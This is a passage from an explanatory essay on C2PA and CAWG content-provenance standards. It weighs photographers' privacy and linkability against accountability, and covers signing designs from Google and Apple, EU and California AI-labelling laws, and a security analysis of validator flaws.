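Readers have to decide which aggregators to trust. *Using the CAWG identity assertion*, the documentation for the Content Authenticity Initiative's software library, warns that a valid signature proves only that whoever controls the aggregator's identifier signed the credential. Anyone can create one type of identifier, so the library trusts only aggregators on a list. Even a reliable aggregator may not know who took the picture. The company Yakoa (2025), proposing additions to the specification, argued that these statements merit "limited trust" because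 creators certify their own roles. An impostor could attach his own verified name to the photojournalist's picture and call himself its creator.

### Preventing copies and misleading additions

The hard binding prevents the replay attack that Scouten described in 2023. Suppose someone copies the newspaper's identity assertion into the manifest of a fake picture. The fake has different pixels, so its hard binding has a different hash. The validator looks in the new claim for the hard binding on the newspaper's list, doesn't find it, and reports a mismatch. If the forger also copies the original hard binding, its hash doesn't match the fake picture. If the forger changes the list to fit the fake, the newspaper's signature fails validation.

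This protection covers only what the newspaper signed. An attacker could put the genuine picture and identity assertion in a new manifest with, say, a misleading caption. The newspaper's signature would remain valid because it never covered the caption. Version 1.0 offered optional defences, including fields where the signer could specify the software and other signers they expected. In version 1.3, CAWG removed the field for other signers and similar fields, and DIF reports no known implementations of them. To avoid being misled, a reader has to see both the newspaper's name and which assertions it signed.

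### Does the split protect privacy?

Supporters see a sensible division of labour. In ToIP's *C2PA & CAWG* (2025), slides from a Trust over IP symposium, C2PA covers "what and how" and CAWG covers "who". A manufacturer can vouch for its camera without knowing who is holding it, and a company that builds only to the core specification doesn't have to handle names. CAWG recommends that cameras that can't restrict access to particular users not hold personal credentials, unless they can use something more secure, such as a digital wallet.

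The split also helps people who do give their names, because a name can be redacted from an identity assertion but not from a signing certificate. In one of CAWG's scenarios, a human rights defender films violence at a protest and sends the footage, with her identity attached, to an organisation that checks it as evidence. The organisation redacts her identity before publishing it.

Redaction also protects a creator's identity better than it protects an unsalted location. An attacker can't test a list of suspected photographers against the remaining hash, because the deleted assertion included a signature that he can't reproduce without the key. He can still tell from the label that the file once contained somebody's identity.

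News publishers want readers to see a name, usually their own. The IPTC, a standards body for the news media, maintains a list of certificates from publishers it has verified as genuine. Its *Preserving Media Provenance Metadata with C2PA* (2025) reports that France Télévisions now signs its daily news broadcasts with its own certificate from that list. Viewers would learn little from the name of the editing software about whether a clip came from the broadcaster. C2PA acknowledges this in its recommendation, which describes the identity behind news content as "often critically important to consumers". Using the publisher's name can also protect its staff, because a newspaper can vouch for a picture without naming the photographer.

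The case against the split is that it only moves the risk to another document, since readers see a person's name whichever group defined the field. In *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review for the World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2025) raise the same concern as the harm assessment, that people may distrust files without credentials. If readers come to expect a name too, they could also distrust anonymous pictures. That would put pressure on creators such as people documenting protests or corruption, whom Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, expects to be reluctant to share images that identify them.

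CAWG's stronger binding adds a risk that the old credentials did not. A photographer whose press credential turned up in a version 1.3 manifest could plausibly say that someone had copied it there. She can no longer plausibly say this if she signs an identity assertion with her own key, which creates a binding that CAWG describes as "non-repudiable". The signature protects her from forged attribution, but it would also help a prosecutor who found an unredacted copy.

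CAWG's threat list in version 1.0 reflects the first of these concerns much more than the second. Its seven threats include copied assertions, lookalike names and stolen keys, but not the risk of exposing someone by correctly naming them in a file. The human rights scenario shows that CAWG was aware of this danger. In August 2026, a CAWG task force was still working on a long-term plan for governing who issues identity credentials.

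The critics are right that version 2.0 did not limit what a manifest can reveal about a person, but the risk is somewhat smaller because a name that might have been permanent is now in an optional assertion that a publisher can remove. How much this helps the photojournalist depends on whether her software omits the assertion unless she asks for it, which the core specification does not control.

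## Privacy against accountability as labelling becomes law, 2025 and 2026

If the photojournalist's software omits the identity assertion, her manifest names nobody, but it still contains a signing certificate. Suppose her camera signs every picture with the same key, and she posts a picture of her garden under her own name and one of the demonstration anonymously. Anyone who compares the two certificates can see that they match and conclude that she took both pictures. This problem, *linkability*, remained after version 2.0 took people out of the core specification.

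### Four ways to hide a signer

Viewers and the issuing authority can both recognise a certificate they have seen before. In March 2026 Paquin compared four ways of protecting signers from recognition by one or both.

The simplest option is a *pseudonymous certificate*, which the signer creates herself. Viewers can link everything she signs with it, which suits an artist who wants a reputation without giving a legal name. But no authority vouches for her, so viewers have to get the certificate from a place they already trust, such as her website.

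With *one-use certificates*, a device obtains a new certificate for every file. Viewers therefore cannot link files by a repeated key, although the issuing authority can still recognise each certificate.

The other two methods use newer cryptography. In BBS, a signature scheme that the Internet Engineering Task Force is standardising, an issuer signs a credential containing several facts about the holder. For each file, the holder derives a new proof that reveals only the facts she selects. A photographer could show that she belongs to a news agency's network without showing which member she is, and even the agency couldn't identify her from the proof.

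Alternatively, the camera can sign as usual, and a program can later replace the signature and certificate with a zero-knowledge proof that both were valid and that the certificate came from a trusted authority. The proof leaves out the public key, serial number and dates that could identify the signer.

| Method | Can viewers link the files? | Can the issuer trace them? | Does C2PA's specification support it? |
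|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous certificate | Yes | There is no outside issuer | Yes |
| One-use certificates | No | Yes | Yes |
| BBS signatures | No | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof over a certificate | No | No | Partly: the camera's signature is standard, but current validators can't process the proof |

Paquin has built prototypes of the last two. Camera buyers, for now, can get only the first two.

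### Google's and Apple's designs

Google chose one-use certificates for its Pixel 10 phones, so each key signs only one picture. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, explain that a phone's hardware must first prove to Google's certificate authority that the phone is genuine and running the real camera app. Users do not log in, because that would give Google a record connecting each person to their certificates. The authority also keeps no logs of IP addresses or similar information.

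Lynch and Hanna conclude that neither Google nor anyone else could use the credentials to link a user's pictures. The design prevents outsiders from doing so because no two pictures share a key. But an issuer can always recognise its own certificates, so the conclusion holds for Google only if the company keeps to its logging policy.

Apple took a different approach with Reference Image, an opt-in camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro. In its technical paper, Apple (2026) criticises C2PA-based systems for the privacy risks that arise when they tie a picture to the public identity of a person or device. The Pixel 10 shows that a C2PA camera can avoid this, at least with respect to viewers.

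Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, describes how Apple's system works. The camera sensor signs the raw pixels with its own key before they leave the hardware. The phone's security chip signs further details, such as the zoom, and the phone adds timestamps from before and after the capture. The result is a "digital negative", which identifies the device and stays on the phone. If the photographer chooses to develop it, the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for processing data that Apple says it cannot see. The servers check the signatures and produce a viewable reference image, which Apple signs. Every reference image has the same Apple signature, so viewers can't tell which phone took it. The security writer Bruce Schneier said the system could verify that several images came from the same iPhone, but Apple's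 stated requirement is that this should not be possible.

The photographer's anonymity therefore depends on Apple's cloud. Developers objected to this soon after the launch, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Apple says that experts can examine the software that develops the negatives. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) was the first study to evaluate the cloud service's privacy by reverse-engineering the part that runs on mobile devices, and it predates the launch of Reference Image.

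Apple also keeps a private record of which sensor took which photograph, so that it can revoke pictures from a compromised sensor. According to a passage of Apple's paper quoted in *Apple's Verified Photography System* (Schneier, 2026), this record contains no image data and the public has no access to it. A court or government might still order Apple to search it. The photographer also has to wait for the development step before sharing. According to Apple's support instructions, quoted by a reader beneath Schneier's post, an undeveloped photo may include the phone's serial number.

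### What an unnamed record can still reveal

For their World Privacy Forum study of September 2025, Kaye and Dixon spent about 20 months reading the specifications and developers' public discussions and interviewing people who had built or used the system. They found that C2PA affects privacy, identity and trust, and they discuss the limits of redaction and the use of CAWG's identity assertions. They also describe how other software can treat credentials as signals of whether media is trustworthy, so a creator who withholds them may look less trustworthy. This kind of study can establish what the framework permits, but not how often it has harmed anyone.

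The same limit applies to *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which WITNESS launched in Geneva in July 2026. Its seven scenarios are hypothetical cases that WITNESS constructed to show how surveillance could happen. WITNESS still supports provenance. Its presenter at the launch called for infrastructure that authenticates content while protecting the people who create it, according to WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*.

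Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes two of the scenarios at length. One concerns the documentary maker whose distributors require C2PA software. The software prompts her for her name, email address and country during setup and, by default, adds her account details to every file she exports, using CAWG's identity assertion. She could turn this off, but the option is in an advanced settings panel that she has never opened. Late in production, she films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising. She sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation abroad, but the file contains her name.

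The program in this story violates the guiding principle on informed consent, but nothing in the specification forbids what it does. One-use certificates wouldn't have helped, because her name is in plain text. The press freedom organisation could redact her name before publishing, but it would already know who she was, and so would anyone who had intercepted the clip.

In the other scenario, a human rights group does take precautions. Where its staff are safe, it signs footage with its name. In a conflict zone it leaves the name out but uses the same tool, whose signature appears on both sets of footage. A hostile government that already knows the group works in the area finds the signature in the conflict footage. It then searches a service that indexes manifests and finds dozens of files with both that signature and the group's name.

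How much this reveals depends on how many other people use the tool. Suppose it has 50,000 users worldwide, but only four organisations in the conflict zone use it. The signature then reduces the suspects to four. If the group had used a popular phone's camera app, the government would have learned very little. Hiding the certificate would only partly help, because the software's name also appears in the claim, which nobody can redact.

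Checking a credential can also compromise the reader's privacy. A validator may contact an outside server to fetch a manifest or ask whether an authority has revoked a certificate. The server can then log the reader's IP address, approximate location, the time and the item checked. WITNESS complains that the specifications provide no consent mechanism or opt-out for this. One-use certificates could make the problem worse because each belongs to a single picture, so a query about the certificate shows which picture the reader has. Apple avoids the problem for its own images by sending revocation lists to devices, which check them locally.

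### What the new laws require

Labelling duties took effect in the European Union and California on the same day, 2 August 2026.

| Law | Who must act | Main duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of generative AI | Mark output as AI-generated in a form that machines can read | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Those who use the AI systems, called deployers | Label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
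| California, SB 942 | AI providers with over a million monthly users | Put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer a visible one, and provide a free detection tool | 2 August 2026 |
| California, AB 853 | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data and show it to users | 2027 |
| California, AB 853 | Makers of cameras and other recording devices | Embed hidden disclosures by default | 2028, for new devices |

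To help companies comply with Article 50, independent experts drew up a code of practice, which the European Commission published in June 2026. Signing it is voluntary and adds no duties beyond the Act, according to the Commission's page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Act's own duties are compulsory, and a provider that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Article 50 requires information about how the content was made but doesn't require the name of the person who typed the prompt.

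The *California AI Transparency Act* defines two kinds of provenance data. *System provenance data* describes the type of device or service that produced a file, or the file's authenticity, and cannot reasonably be associated with a particular user. *Personal provenance data* includes personal information, as well as unique device details that can reasonably be associated with a user. The Act requires a provider's detection tool to display any system provenance data it finds and forbids it to display personal provenance data.

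The line is less clear for signatures and identifiers. The hidden disclosure includes the AI provider's name, the system's name and version, the time, and a unique identifier for the content. A provider that keeps the right logs could match this identifier to a customer's account. Platforms face a related problem because AB 853 prohibits stripping out system provenance data and digital signatures, as Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Legislative Scoring Report* (2025) notes in its review of the bill shortly before it became law. If a camera reuses one certificate, its signature is arguably personal data, but a platform that removed it could be breaking the law. Using each certificate only once would largely avoid this conflict.

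### How a mandate weakens opt-in

Neither law requires people to name themselves, but both reduce the choice that C2PA's principles promised. Someone who generates an image with a covered AI system can't decline the mark. This is deliberate, since a label that deceivers could turn off would be of little use. For cameras, California's rule replaces opt-in with opt-out. Users may be able to switch the disclosure off, but they have to know it is there, and WITNESS's documentary maker didn't know.

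A mandate also changes how people interpret a file without a label. Lynch and Hanna cite research on the "implied truth effect", in which people who see labels on AI content assume that everything unlabelled is real. Google's solution is to divide media into files with verifiable proof of how they were made and files without it. This avoids implying that unlabelled files are real, but it may lead people to distrust them, because it puts a photographer who leaves out her credentials for safety in the same category as a forger.

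Once tools and platforms handle credentials routinely, a government can easily demand names as well. WITNESS points out that a state could require journalists to register their identities before their work could carry verified credentials, and that this would need no change to the specifications. It considers the more likely danger in the near term to be a well-meaning regulator who mandates C2PA credentials without understanding the consequences.

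### The case for accountability

People have good reasons to want to know who signed a file. If someone labels a genuine photograph of police violence as AI-generated, the injured protester needs somebody who can correct the label, pay compensation or face a penalty. But a signature from a popular editing program identifies only the program. Such a lie also does more damage once labelling laws lead the public to rely on labels.

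Courts and newsrooms also need witnesses. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a valid signature doesn't show that a scene is true and can't reveal events that nobody recorded. A judge or an editor can't question a manifest, so they will want to ask the photographer where she stood, what happened before she took the picture, and whether anyone staged the scene.

The photographer Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III could be used to sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. An issuer that can recognise a dishonest signer's certificates can revoke those without affecting honest photographers. The most private methods give up some of this ability. Paquin's zero-knowledge proof shows that a certificate was valid when a program made the anonymous copy. If someone later discovers that a thief had the key, viewers can't tell from the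 proofs which pictures to distrust.

Linkability also benefits honest signers. Readers can judge an anonymous source by its earlier pictures only if they can tell which pictures came from it. Kaye and Dixon report that some creators want their names attached to everything they make because it helps them assert their rights.

### Who needs to know the name?

Most of these needs don't require a name that every viewer can read. The law places the duty to mark AI output on the provider, a company that regulators can already identify and fine. If a deployer publishes an unlabelled deepfake, the authorities can investigate that case without every file naming its user.

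An organisation can often take responsibility in place of the witness. A newspaper that knows the photojournalist can question her, sign the picture in its own name and answer for it publicly. Similarly, the AI Act's labelling duty doesn't apply to text if a human has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it.

Under this arrangement, a court may still be able to force the newspaper to reveal its source. Paquin describes a news organisation that, for this reason, prefers not to know which of its photographers took a picture. But such an organisation can't question the photographer, so its assurance is weaker. A witness without a publisher may have nobody to vouch for her.

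Revocation requires the issuer, but not the public, to know which pictures came from a bad device. Apple's private record makes this possible, but others may want to seize that record. A reader of Schneier's blog warned that someone could also compromise a journalist's phone to invalidate all her evidence.

The privacy side therefore has the better argument about AI labels. Content used as evidence is a harder case, and the accountability side is right that somebody must be able to find the witness. But an editor or a judge can do that in the particular cases where the truth is disputed.

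### How much a signature can prove

Both sides tend to assume that the signed record is reliable. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues tested this assumption in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), an independent security analysis of versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification. They concluded that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence.

They replaced a picture's trusted timestamp, and validators displayed the new date without a warning. They also changed the location in a picture from a Pixel 10 Pro, which excludes GPS data from the hash, and a conforming validator displayed the false location. Months after Nikon's revocation, one conforming validator still reported the signature on Horshack's AI image as valid. Another reported it as invalid, but neither showed the revocation. A file from an Arizona state pilot validated in January 2025 but failed a year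 later, although nobody had changed it. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

Adding the photographer's name would not fix any of this and could mislead people further. If someone alters the location after she signs, readers may see her name next to a place she never recorded.

Two of these flaws come from attempts to protect privacy. C2PA made revocation checks optional because an online query can expose the person checking, and it allows parts of a file to stay outside the hash so that people can remove details such as location. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that better engineering would improve both security and privacy. Validators could download lists of revoked certificates, as Apple's devices do for Apple's own images, to detect a compromised camera without revealing which picture they were checking. Additional signatures could let people remove a location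 without letting anyone insert a false one. C2PA adopted some of the team's suggestions in version 2.3, but addressed none of the team's other concerns in version 2.4, in April 2026.
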